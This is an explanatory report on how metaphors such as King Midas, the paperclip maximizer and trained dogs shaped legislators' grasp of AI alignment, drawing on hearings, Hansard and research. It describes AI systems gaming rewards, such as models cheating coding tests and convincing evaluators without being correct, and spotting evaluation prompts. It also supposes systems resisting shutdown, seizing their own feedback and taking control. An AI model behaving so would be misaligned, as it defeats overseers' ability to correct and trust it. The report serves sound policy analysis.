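# How metaphors for AI risk shaped legislators' understanding of the alignment problem

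## The alignment problem and the legislative record

The alignment problem is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what people intend. Researchers who explain it to legislators have used a few stories and comparisons: King Midas, whose touch turned his food to gold; the gorillas, whose survival now depends on humans; a machine that makes paperclips without limit; and a runaway train. Each is only partly accurate about the technical problem. The official record only partly shows whether any of them changed what a member of the US Congress or the UK Parliament thought or did.

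A hypothetical town council illustrates the alignment problem on a small scale. It buys an AI system to handle complaints about potholes, noise and missed bin collections, and instructs it to reduce the number of open complaints. The council wants the potholes filled, but the system reduces the number faster by marking complaints as resolved while the potholes remain. The system has followed its instruction literally, without any malfunction or attack.

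A misspecified objective is a goal given to a system that leaves out or misstates something people care about. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science that over 100 experts helped to prepare, calls this "goal misspecification" and cites a real instance. Researchers gave AI systems feedback on their answers, with human evaluators' approval standing in for correctness. The systems became better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at producing correct ones.

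A learned goal is a goal that a system acquires in training. It may differ from the one its makers had in mind, even when their instruction is faultless. Suppose the council's supplier trained the system on old complaints and rewarded it only when a crew had really made the repair, and that in every one of those cases the resident wrote back to say thank you. Getting repairs done and getting thanked would then fit the training equally well. The supplier would find out which goal the system had acquired only when the two called for different actions, such as when a polite apology would earn thanks without a repair.

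Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old place. Bengio and colleagues call this "goal misgeneralisation". More careful wording of the objective would not have helped, because the coin and its location always went together in training. Training with the coin in many places might have helped, and testing with a moved coin did expose the fault. A story about a carelessly worded wish therefore illustrates a badly specified objective but not goal misgeneralisation.

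Literal explanations can also omit misgeneralisation. The House of Lords Library briefed members of the UK's upper house for a short debate on 8 January 2026. Its briefing explained that misalignment can arise through goal misspecification but did not mention misgeneralisation.

### Loss of control and misuse

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, and they list three conditions for it. The system must have capabilities that could undermine control and a propensity to use them that way, and people must deploy it where it has the access and opportunity to do so. Misalignment is the usual explanation for the propensity, since a system with the wrong goal might conceal its actions or resist shutdown to keep pursuing that goal. Several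 of the threat models collected in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) involve misalignment of this kind, including Cotra's 2022 argument that the most straightforward route to advanced AI probably ends in loss of control unless developers take specific countermeasures.

Misalignment and loss of control can each occur without the other. The council's complaints software is misaligned, but the council can switch it off the day somebody notices the potholes. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) argues that sufficient disruption by AI can cause people to lose control without any AI gaining it. The House of Lords Library described to peers a "passive" route, in which people stop exercising proper oversight because automated decisions come too fast or because they trust those decisions too much. Experts disagree widely about how likely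 any of this is. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others think such catastrophes are implausible. Much of the argument about the extreme cases concerns superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. An official who searched the complaints system for residents critical of the mayor, in order to punish them, would be misusing it, and the system would be doing what the official intended. The Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the UK's AI Safety Summit in 2023, distinguishes "intentional misuse" from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The two can overlap, since somebody could deliberately build a system to escape control. The distinction still matters for lawmaking because a criminal penalty can deter people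 from misusing a system but does little to prevent the system from behaving in ways an honest user didn't expect.

In live exchanges, speakers easily conflate what people might do with AI and what an AI system might do itself. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), the printed record of a subcommittee hearing on 16 May 2023, contains an example. Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology, intentionally or not, to kill everyone. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, responded by proposing safety standards, giving as an example a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape "into the wild". Nobody remarked that he had moved from a hypothesis about people to a question about the system.

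### Why comparisons reach legislators

Legislators can also misunderstand plain statements of the risk. At the same hearing, the chair, Senator Richard Blumenthal, quoted Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence is "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and suggested that Altman "may have had in mind the effect on jobs". Altman responded by talking about jobs. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that employment was probably not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had not yet said what was.

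Witnesses use metaphors partly because they have little time to explain. House committees ask witnesses for written statements in advance and limit their spoken presentations to "brief summaries", according to the Congressional Research Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025). Members then question each witness under a five-minute rule. The Senate hearing of May 2023 had seven-minute rounds. Senator Lindsey Graham spent most of his on liability and licensing, then asked how AI could change warfare and told Altman he had one minute. A proper explanation of the coin experiment would take most of that minute.

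Few members of Congress have a technical background. The Congressional Research Service's *Membership of the 119th Congress* (2025) counts 10 engineers, two physicists, two chemists and five software company executives among 541 members. It also lists a software engineer and a computer systems analyst under other occupations. Some of these may be the same people, since members can declare several occupations. By comparison, 187 members have law degrees. Occupation is weak evidence of what a member understands, but some senators have also questioned Congress's expertise. Kennedy offered as a hypothesis that many members "do not understand artificial intelligence", and Senator Richard Durbin doubted that Congress responds "quickly and with enough expertise".

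Kennedy also asked for plain English. When Christina Montgomery of IBM spoke of transparency and governance, he kept stopping her to ask what she meant. Marcus proposed "a safety review like we use with the FDA", the agency that approves medicines in the United States. Kennedy called that "a good one", though he added that he was not sure he agreed with it. Altman, who went next, used no comparison. He listed a licensing agency, a set of tests and independent audits, and Kennedy asked him to send the details. Kennedy seems to have wanted concrete proposals, with or without a comparison, though naming a familiar agency is a quick way to make a proposal concrete.

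Legislators also learn about AI risk from briefings. The House of Lords Library briefing of January 2026, which takes about 15 minutes to read, explains loss of control almost entirely in literal terms. But it also quotes the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, who said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios".

That remark is a metaphor in the broad sense used in Matthijs Maas's literature review for LawAI, *AI is Like…*. Strictly, a metaphor is an implied comparison between unlike things, while an analogy is a comparison meant to predict or explain. Maas uses the two words more or less interchangeably for any framing that describes an AI issue by reference to a different phenomenon, technology or historical event that people assume is comparable in some way relevant to the response. The rest of this report uses "metaphor" in the same broad sense, to include analogies,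 similes, illustrative stories and historical precedents. "Frame" is a broader term for a way of presenting an issue that makes some causes and remedies more prominent than others, and it need not involve a comparison.

Maas's catalogue of 55 analogies is broad enough to include "agent", "tool" and "black box", which engineers use every day without feeling that they are comparing anything. If these terms count as metaphors, nearly every page of a hearing on AI contains one, and we would learn very little from just counting them.

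### What each kind of record can show

Written testimony is the best guide to what a witness wanted legislators to take away, because the witness had time to choose a comparison and space to explain it. But it does not show that anyone read the statement. Oral testimony shows what the witness kept when time was short. If a metaphor appears in the written statement but not in the spoken summary, legislators may never have encountered it.

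Members' responses would appear in their own questions and speeches, which researchers can easily miss. A guide on the U.S. Senate website, archived in 2013, warned that the testimony committees post soon after a hearing is generally the prepared statements, without the questions and answers. The full record can take months or years to appear, and that of the May 2023 hearing was printed in 2024. Hendrix (2023), in *Transcript*, published a "rush transcript" of that hearing on the same day and told readers to check quotations against the video. Some congressional committees release preliminary transcripts with a warning that they have not yet reviewed who said what. Final transcripts are more reliable. The Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2015) explains that House transcripts must be at least "substantially verbatim", and that speakers may make only technical,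 grammatical and typographical corrections. It also says that committee staff may draft questions tailored to each witness's statement, so a member who repeats a witness's metaphor may be reading a question an aide wrote.

Hansard, the official report of debates in both Houses of the UK Parliament, records speeches, decisions and votes. It too is "substantially verbatim", with repetitions and obvious mistakes removed. Feldman (2025), in *Unfit for Hansard?*, quotes the fuller definition in Erskine May, the standard manual of parliamentary procedure, under which the report omits nothing that "illustrates the argument". A metaphor should therefore survive the editing, but a count of how often a speaker repeated it is less reliable. Remarks can also be removed. Feldman cites a Speaker's statement from January 2008 that two would be taken out of the permanent record. Select committees, which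 question ministers and outside experts, publish their oral evidence separately, often first as an uncorrected transcript that neither members nor witnesses have checked.

A committee report shows what a group of legislators was willing to endorse, and it often cites the evidence behind its conclusions. It is therefore the most likely place to find a committee adopting a witness's comparison. But staff draft these reports and members negotiate over them, so researchers can seldom attribute a phrase to one person's understanding. Bills are even less direct evidence of how legislators understood the problem. They consist mainly of definitions, duties and penalties, so a metaphor that influenced a bill would normally leave only an indirect trace, such as a clause that fits the metaphor's picture of the danger. The same clause could also have other origins. A bill that never passes is evidence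 only about its sponsors.

### Appearance, uptake and effect

The sentence "the metaphor influenced Congress" can mean three things. It can mean that somebody said or wrote the metaphor on the record (appearance), that a legislator repeated it or built on it (uptake), or that it changed a judgement, a vote or a legal text (effect).

Suppose a witness writes to a committee that a trained AI system is like a guard dog that behaves only while the trainer is watching. This is an appearance of the metaphor. If a committee member asks a minister two weeks later who checks on the dog once the trainer has left the room, that is uptake. The same member is drafting a bill that requires developers to test their systems. She adds a clause requiring tests that a system cannot recognise as tests, and tells the chamber that the guard dog comparison changed her mind. The new clause and her explanation together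 are about the strongest evidence of effect one could find.

The evidence is still not conclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that AI models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, and a member who had read this might have written the same clause without hearing the dog metaphor. Her own testimony and a comparison of the drafts from before and after the hearing strengthen the case that the metaphor mattered, since timing alone would prove very little. Maas, who traces the influence of metaphors through five stages from invention to the courts, also cautions that their power over policy is not "absolute and irrevocable".

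A metaphor's appearance in the record is the easiest of the three to establish and the least informative, as the May 2023 hearing shows. The spoken part ends before page 57 of a volume that runs past page 1,480. A single report submitted by an advocacy group, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, takes up more than 1,200 of those pages. If a word search found a famous metaphor in that report, it would show only that the group had submitted it, not that any senator had read or heard it.

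When a legislator repeats a witness's metaphor, that is better evidence of its influence than the witness's use of it alone, though not necessarily evidence that it shaped the legislator's understanding of alignment. Marcus told the same hearing that companies had built machines "like bulls in a china shop". Within minutes Blumenthal answered that some might call it a bomb in a china shop, and he soon moved on to the factual mistakes that chatbots make. He plainly enjoyed the image, but his reply did not address what goals a system pursues. Researchers who work on alignment testified before the same subcommittee on 25 July 2023.

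A metaphor's absence from the record is also ambiguous, because members talk to researchers, company staff and campaigners in private, and most of those conversations leave no transcript. A metaphor that is rare in hearings could have been common in these conversations, but that claim would need other evidence, such as a member's own account.

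## King Midas: a wish granted literally

In Ovid's telling, the god Bacchus grants King Midas a wish in return for a favour. Midas asks that everything he touches turn to gold, and is delighted until his food turns to gold too. He begs Bacchus to take the gift back, and the god lets him wash it off in a river. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) opens with the story but leaves out the rescue. In its version, Midas starves to death because his wish was an "incomplete" representation of what he wanted. He also wanted to eat, but took that for granted and didn't mention it.

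Midas had set a misspecified objective, and the two endings differ over whether he could take it back. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, worried both that people would give machines the wrong objective and that they would be unable to correct it in time. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) starts with a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. Wiener disagreed with the common assumption that a machine could do only what somebody had put into it, and that people could therefore always step in. He thought people might understand the machine's strategy only long after it had finished acting.

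Wiener illustrated this with stories, though Midas was not among them. The sorcerer's apprentice sets a broom to carrying water and nearly drowns because he can't stop it. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation after factory machinery kills his son. Wiener added a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner goes bankrupt on unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped six months earlier. The example resembles the paperclip maximizer, with milder consequences. He also imagined a machine that learns to fight from war games, since humanity would not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might sacrifice the country's survival to win on points.

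Wiener concluded that if we cannot efficiently interfere with a machine once it has started, we need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is what we actually want. If the owner of a bottle factory can stop a machine with the wrong purpose in time, he loses only some bottles.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, stated the problem more exactly and added the comparison to Midas. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) considers a system that optimises a function of n variables when its objective depends on only k of them. Such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values", and if people care about one of those variables, they may hate the result. Russell compared this to the genie in the lamp, the sorcerer's apprentice and King Midas: "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He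 named it the King Midas problem in his 2019 book *Human Compatible* (quoted in Goodreads, *Human Compatible Quotes*) and used the name before the US Senate in 2023.

### Why the neglected variables go to extremes

Suppose the share of outrage posts in a social media feed, s, can be anything from 0 to 1. Clicks are 100 + 50s. Outrage also does harm worth 80s on the same scale, but the system has no information about this harm. The feed's true value is clicks minus harm, or 100 − 30s.

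| Share of outrage posts (s) | Clicks | Uncounted harm | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 40 | 85 |
| 1 | 150 | 80 | 70 |

The system picks s = 1, because every extra outrage post brings clicks and carries no penalty. It gets 150 clicks, while true value falls from 100 to 70, a loss that the click count doesn't show.

Suppose the engineers then notice the harm and add a penalty for it, but estimate the harm at half its real size. The system now maximises 100 + 50s − 40s, which still grows with s, so it still picks s = 1. Any penalty below 62.5% of the real harm (50 divided by 80) leaves the feed unchanged; above that, the system switches to s = 0.

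This abruptness arises because the example's relationships are linear. If users tired of outrage, so that clicks were 100 + 50s − 50s², the system would stop at s = 0.5, with 112.5 clicks and a true value of 72.5. No variable would reach its limit, but the users would hardly be better off. Russell claimed only that variables "often" go to extremes, and the Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that even this is "not immediately obvious". The post accepts that the claim is likely to hold when the system drives the counted variables to unusual values. The claim may fail when they only need to reach plausible ones.

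Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved a version of the claim. In their model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, a robot's objective includes only some of them, and limited resources force trade-offs among all the attributes. If the robot's optimisation settles, every omitted attribute ends up at its minimum. This is because if an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher.

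They also use a feed as their example. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares is capped at 100 to represent users' limited attention. The best possible feed scores 5 on each attribute, for a total of 20. But diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the designers reward only revenue and engagement quality. If no attribute can go below zero, the system ends up with about 7.1 on each of those two and zero on the others, for a total of about 14.

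When Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ran this example, true value rose at first, levelled off and then fell quickly, so a short trial before release might catch only the rise. They acknowledge that driving an omitted attribute to its minimum need not be disastrous. They prove that it must be, roughly, when that attribute can fall far enough and no attribute can be increased indefinitely while overall value stays acceptable.

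### Social media as the illustration

When Russell testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, he used social media as his example of the King Midas problem. In his opening statement, printed in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *AI Regulation*, he told senators without qualification that social media algorithms, trained to maximise clicks, had "learned to do so by manipulating human users" and polarising societies.

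His longer statement, *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell*, was more careful in places. Russell said outright that companies train these systems to maximise clicks or engagement. For the claim that the systems learn to change users so that their clicks become easier to predict, he relied on "theoretical analysis and simulations", citing a 2022 paper he co-authored. He then inferred polarisation by "common sense": people with more extreme views are more predictable, so one would expect the system to produce more of them. He added that outsiders could not run large-scale experiments to check, because the companies were secretive and would not engage with researchers in good faith. In his essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he said only that the effect "may be contributing" to polarisation.

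The mechanism is plausible, but a simulation is weak evidence for the claim the senators heard. It shows what an algorithm would do to simulated users, and the researchers have to assume how easily those users change their minds. It can't show how much of a real country's polarisation comes from feeds rather than from television or party strategy.

The Midas point holds without the manipulation claim. In the example with 80s of harm, the feed shows people what they click on and ignores a cost, without changing anyone's personality. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make this more modest claim, writing that the gap between engagement metrics and what people value contributes to clickbait, misinformation, addiction and polarisation.

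Another problem with the illustration is that the company is not much like Midas, who suffered from his own wish. A company that asks for clicks gets them, uses them to sell advertising, and leaves most of the harm to its users and everyone else. That is at least partly a conflict of interest. A legislator might reasonably respond with liability or a tax, but neither would help a company that had tried and failed to say what it wanted.

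### Two genies and two dogs

A genie can also stand for a danger other than a wish granted literally. In the House of Lords on 8 January 2026, Baroness Cass called for action before the "point of no return", when "the genie is out of the bottle", according to Parallel Parliament (2026), a website that republishes Hansard. She was complaining that the government had not yet legislated and that company executives were making decisions they should not be making alone. Nobody makes a wish in her image, and the genie would be dangerous even if it understood everyone perfectly, because nobody can put it back. The image supports acting before release but has no bearing on how well anyone specifies an objective.

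Since 1960, writers have confused the genie that grants wishes literally with the genie that means harm. Wiener listed the fisherman and the genie from the *Arabian Nights* among his tales of literal-minded magic, but in his own summary the fisherman's mistake is breaking the seal on the bottle, which releases a genie that has vowed to destroy him. Russell (2022) joked in *If We Succeed* that "our third wish is always to undo the first two wishes", but a third wish can do that only if the genie is still taking instructions.

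Michael Osborne, a professor of machine learning at Oxford, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that a dog in Paris in 1908 rescued a child from the Seine and was given a piece of steak (*Governance of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, 2023, transcript for 25 January 2023). More rescues followed, he said, until somebody found that the dog was pushing children in. Osborne said that AI meets "the goals that we say, not the goals that we want". This is the Midas problem again, except that nobody worded a wish. The dog learned what produced steak because people rewarded it for rescues.

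Michael Cohen, a doctoral student at Oxford, also used a dog as an analogy when he spoke to the committee. A dog trained with treats learns to do what earns them, he said, but if it finds the treat cupboard it can help itself without doing what you wanted. A bear in the woods would probably take a whole bag of treats by force. Cohen argued that AI training works in a broadly similar way, so a superhuman system that could gain control of its own feedback would do so. It would then use as much energy as it could to keep that control, leaving no energy for people.

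The Parisians might have fixed the problem with Osborne's dog by no longer rewarding it for each rescue. Changing the rewards would not help with Cohen's dog, because once it can open the treat cupboard it no longer needs to please anyone. Cohen therefore asked for regulation rather than better goals. He told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee that systems that only predict, or that imitate people, do not carry this risk, and that regulators should target "long-term-planning artificial agents using a learned model of the world".

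The cupboard story also has a weakness, because it assumes that training teaches the system to pursue the reward itself. Training might instead give it a goal that merely coincided with the reward, as with the agent that went to the coin's old location. A dog that had come to enjoy fetching might walk past the cupboard. Some AI systems might behave like Cohen's dog and others might not, and we can't tell which from a story about animals.

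### Better wording and unknown objectives

Midas could have asked for a touch that turned things to gold only when he wanted. Anyone who hears the myth is likely to think of this and conclude that developers need to write more careful instructions.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* uses an imagined device that grants wishes literally to explain why it is hard to word a wish safely. Asked to get your elderly mother out of a burning building, the device satisfies the request by blowing up the building. Neither you nor a neighbour would ever consider that plan, so you wouldn't think to forbid it. *Edge instantiation* adds that ambiguity is only part of the problem, because the highest-scoring solutions tend to lie at the edge of what is possible, while the person who wrote the instruction was picturing ordinary cases. For example, a system told to maximise the number of smiling faces would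 make them as small as possible to fit more of them in.

Russell wants to stop giving machines fixed objectives, rather than word those objectives better. He proposes that a machine should aim only to satisfy human preferences, start out uncertain about what they are, and learn about them from what people do. Under certain assumptions, such a machine has a reason to let people switch it off, because their reaching for the switch is evidence about what they want. In the myth, Bacchus would have asked Midas whether he wanted his food turned to gold too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell reach a related conclusion with a model in which a person who can revise the robot's objective at regular intervals can end up better off, even when each version is incomplete.

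The myth is even less accurate for large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Midas knew what he had asked for, and in 2022 Russell expected that AI developers would too, since the dangerous objectives would be "ones that we ourselves have inserted". In the Senate a year later, he called the King Midas problem "the core problem", but two sentences later he made an exception for the technology that had prompted the hearings. "But with LLMs we don't even know what their objectives are," he said, according to the Center for Human-Compatible AI's transcript. In *Written Statement of Stuart Russell* (2023), submitted to a Senate forum that December, he repeated both points and called the situation with language models "worse".

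Russell explained his reasoning in his July testimony. Developers train a language model to imitate human writing, and people write with goals such as winning an argument, selling something or finding a spouse. Russell thought it reasonable to expect that a model would pick up some of these goals and that something in a conversation could activate one. His example was a version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that told a *New York Times* journalist, for pages, that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. Nobody at Microsoft had wished for this behavior, and Russell's explanation of it was a conjecture, since he also said that nobody could look inside the model and check.

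A senator who remembered only the Midas story from the hearing would know to ask a company what instructions it gives its models. That is worth asking, but even a truthful answer might not reveal what the models had learned to pursue.

### Reward hacking

The Midas story still applies to part of how developers make language models. Imitation is only the first stage of training. In a later stage, as Russell explained in writing, thousands of people rank the model's answers. The system learns a measure of quality from these rankings and is then trained to score well on it. People supplied that objective, and it can differ from what they want, as Midas's wish did. Bengio and colleagues' example of systems that became more convincing without becoming more correct illustrates this mismatch.

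The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes another kind of training, in which an automatic checker scores the model's mathematics or code by its outcome. This is closer to a wish than anything in Russell's account of imitation, because the developers want working software but reward any software that satisfies the checker.

This failure is called reward hacking, which *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defines as exploiting a flaw in the reward function to get the reward without learning the behaviour the reward was meant to encourage. For instance, a model rewarded when its program passes ten tests could write a program that recognises those tests and prints the expected answers.

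That paper tested whether a model that learns to cheat in this way on coding tasks becomes worse in general. It compared a version of OpenAI's o3-mini that had learned to reward hack with a baseline version, measuring both as training went on. Deception involving tools became more common in the reward-hacking model and less common in the baseline, so cheating on code had spread to another kind of dishonesty. But every model in the comparison scored 0% on the paper's main test for misalignment. One test can't rule out other changes, but the result does count against the idea that a model that cheats on coding tasks will become malicious in general.

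*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* gives a more pessimistic account of the wider evidence and calls reward hacking "highly generalizable". The survey argues that because large models work on open-ended tasks and can reason about how people are evaluating them, reward hacking is no longer a set of separate bugs that engineers can fix one at a time. If that is right, it weakens the case for the "better wording" response, since a capable model would look for another flaw after each correction. But the rise in tool deception and the 0% score came from the same set of experiments, so how far reward hacking generalizes seems to depend a good deal on what researchers measure.

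Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, concede that most known examples of reward hacking have been benign and that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. They then use a mathematical argument, without experiments, to examine what happens as systems become more capable. An untrained robot that knows nothing about the world or its user's wishes falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. A superintelligent robot that understands the world perfectly but pursues an arbitrary goal would rearrange everything to suit that goal. Marklund and colleagues define a catastrophe as any outcome worse than a threshold set between these two.

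Marklund and colleagues prove that, under conditions they consider natural, a sufficiently capable system with a fixed objective ends up below the threshold unless its designer has supplied an impractically large amount of information about what people want. In their model, better wording would work in principle, but the wish would be far too long for anyone to write. The result also holds when the system learns its objective from people's choices, because those choices would have to contain the same amount of information. They say the result covers any objective that today's industrial methods produce.

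The proof covers systems that fully optimise a fixed objective about outcomes. It does not cover systems whose developers revise the objective as they go, or systems trained to imitate what people do, which Cohen had also exempted. Russell said nobody knew whether a trained language model optimises anything so single-mindedly. For systems that do, Marklund and colleagues recommend limiting the system's capabilities, and they show that the right limit would avert catastrophe and still leave people better off than without the system.

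## The paperclip maximizer: a harmless goal pursued without limit

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the paperclip maximizer in a few sentences of a short 2003 paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted to show that a superintelligence could have an arbitrary goal, so he imagined one that aims only to make as many paperclips as possible and resists every attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he suggested that a well-meaning team of programmers could create such a machine by making a big mistake in designing its goals. It would then turn first the Earth and then more and more of space into paperclip factories.

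Retellings have added details to the original story. TDWI's *Paperclips and the End of the World* (2026), a popular introduction, gives 2003 as the date of a version in which the AI also turns the atoms of human bodies into paperclips, but that detail came later. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued since the early 2000s that advanced AI could destroy humanity, wrote in 2008 that an AI need not hate you to find another use for your atoms. Bostrom put human bodies into the paperclip story in a 2014 interview with the *Huffington Post*. In his book *Superintelligence*, published the same year, an AI that manages a factory is given the goal of maximising paperclip production.

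### An order for paperclips, or an accident in training

The Alignment Forum's entry on the idea credits Yudkowsky with mentioning it first, on the extropians' mailing list, a discussion group for enthusiasts of future technology. According to the entry, many people thought the story was about an AI that somebody had told to make paperclips, and concluded that people had failed to give it the correct goal. Yudkowsky has since said he meant an AI that people gave some other goal, but whose internal processes settled on one that looks completely arbitrary to a human. The entry now calls the machine a "squiggle maximizer", which makes as many molecular squiggles as it can, a product that nobody would think a person had requested.

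| | Factory order | Training accident |
|---|---|---|
| What people asked for | Paperclips | Something else, perhaps something sensible |
| What the system pursues | Paperclips, far beyond the number anyone wanted | A pattern nobody chose, such as tiny squiggles |
| Where the fault lies | A misspecified objective | A learned goal that differs from the intended one |
| Would a better instruction help? | Perhaps | No |
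| Could an inspector find the fault by reading the instruction? | Yes, in principle | No |

In the factory version of the story, the AI pursues the goal it was given too literally, as in the Midas story. In the training-accident version, the AI learns a goal its designers didn't intend, like the agent that ran to the coin's old location, but it is capable enough to take over the planet. Bostrom's 2003 wording fits either version, since "a big mistake" in designing a goal system might be a bad instruction or a bad way of training. His later factory example fits only the first, and readers who had met the story there could hardly have guessed what Yudkowsky says he meant.

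### Can a very intelligent system have a stupid goal?

The argument behind the story has three premises, which are easier to assess separately. The first is that intelligence and goals can vary independently. The second is that resources and survival are useful for almost any goal. The third is that a capable enough system will pursue both, and succeed, at people's expense.

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. The thesis is a response to the natural thought that a machine clever enough to dismantle the Earth would notice that paperclips aren't worth it. GreaterWrong's *Paperclip Maximizer* explains that noticing this would not lead the AI to change its goal, because it judges every action by the number of paperclips that result, and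 changing its goal would result in fewer.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, objects that intelligence may not be separable in this way. In *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), she argues that nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports the idea of a pure rationality separate from emotions, culture and common sense. These parts of human intelligence seem to be tightly connected, and a machine might need many of them before it could outwit anyone.

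The usual reply to Mitchell is that her evidence comes from humans, who share an evolutionary history. A chess program already plays better than any person without having any view on whether chess matters. Mitchell could fairly answer that a chess program can do nothing else, whereas the dispute is about general intelligence, and no superintelligence exists to test either position.

Even if Bostrom is right, the orthogonality thesis implies only that a highly intelligent paperclip maximizer is possible. Many possible things will never be built by any company, and the thesis doesn't establish how likely training is to produce a system with goals that people would find alien.

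### Why almost any goal makes resources useful

The second premise, which Bostrom called instrumental convergence, builds on Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An instrumental goal is one that a system pursues because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom argued that very different final goals lead to the same few instrumental ones: to survive, keep the final goal intact, become more capable and acquire resources.

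In a toy example, an agent must choose one of ten rooms in which to spend the rest of its existence. Room A is open, but the other nine are behind a locked door, and the key is hanging on the wall. The agent's goal is a ranking of the ten rooms, and taking the key has no downside. If every ranking is equally likely, room A comes top in only one case out of ten, so nine goals in ten give the agent a reason to take the key, even though none of those goals involves the key. Money, computing power and staying switched on are like the key because they keep more outcomes within reach.

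Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a more general version in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). In many environments, keeping options open is the best strategy for most possible goals. Turner has since cautioned against treating this as a forecast about real AI systems, and the corridor example shows why. The nine-in-ten figure assumes that every ranking is equally likely, but developers don't choose goals at random. If training reliably produced agents that preferred room A, none of them would have a reason to get the key.

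Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador rejected the premise in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argued that humans want to survive and dominate because evolution gave them those drives, and that machines, which did not evolve, will not have them unless somebody builds them in.

This misses the argument, because the agent in the corridor takes the key without any drive to own keys. Russell made the same point to LeCun in an online exchange that year, using the example of a robot that can't fetch the coffee if somebody has switched it off. LeCun gave a stronger answer there, saying that people would have to be extraordinarily stupid to give a very powerful machine an open-ended goal without safeguards, and that they could add the safeguards to its objective. He now disputed whether anyone would set such a goal, rather than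 what would follow from it.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thought that limiting the number of paperclips might not be a sufficient safeguard. Suppose an AI must make exactly one million paperclips, and scores 1 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails. It makes them, counts them and calculates a 99.9999% probability that the number is right, so its expected score is 0.999999. A second counting machine would raise that to 0.9999999. The improvement is tiny, but the goal doesn't penalize building counting machines, so the AI builds another, and then a better one.

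A penalty of one millionth of a point per machine would stop the AI from building a second one, because the second machine would add less than that to its score. This fault is easy to correct once somebody has seen it, but the designers would still need penalties for everything else the AI might build, use up or break while checking its work. Bostrom also considered an AI that settles for a 95% chance of success. It would have no reason to go on counting forever, but its goal would still allow a drastic plan that gave at least that chance.

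### Would it get what it wants?

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that the whole story is self-refuting. He said it assumes that people are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and that the machine can rearrange matter at will but can't work out what its makers meant.

Pinker himself partly supplies the standard answer to the complaint about the machine when he insists that being smart is not the same as wanting something. A swindler understands what his victims want, and the paperclip maximizer might understand what its makers want just as well without being motivated to provide it.

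Pinker's complaint about the people is harder to answer. He adds that intelligence isn't a magic power, and that an AI without human cooperation would be a brain in a vat. Bostrom's superintelligence overcomes this by being vastly cleverer than everyone else, which more or less assumes the conclusion. GreaterWrong describes a less dramatic route, in which society grows more automated and the first system with roughly general intelligence might use a fairly narrow trick to take over the rest. That system wouldn't need to build its own factories, because people would already have connected them.

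This version seems easier to defend. It also makes the outcome depend on many ordinary decisions about what to automate and who can override it, and a legislature can influence those decisions.

### What language models do to the argument

Current language models don't fit the story well. Bostrom's machine chooses every action by how much it would increase one quantity. Developers train language models to score well on single quantities, but that doesn't mean the finished model tries to increase any quantity. Its apparent goals vary a good deal with what people ask it to do.

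This weakens the factory story most. A language model asked to run a paperclip business will probably plan a budget and sensible production targets, because it has learned from human writing what such a request normally means. Pinker's remark about misunderstanding seems more convincing here than it did as a reply to Bostrom. Yudkowsky's training accident avoids this objection because it doesn't depend on a misunderstanding. But it requires training to produce one strange goal that the system pursues without limit, whereas language models seem to acquire a mix of tendencies, many of them recognisably human.

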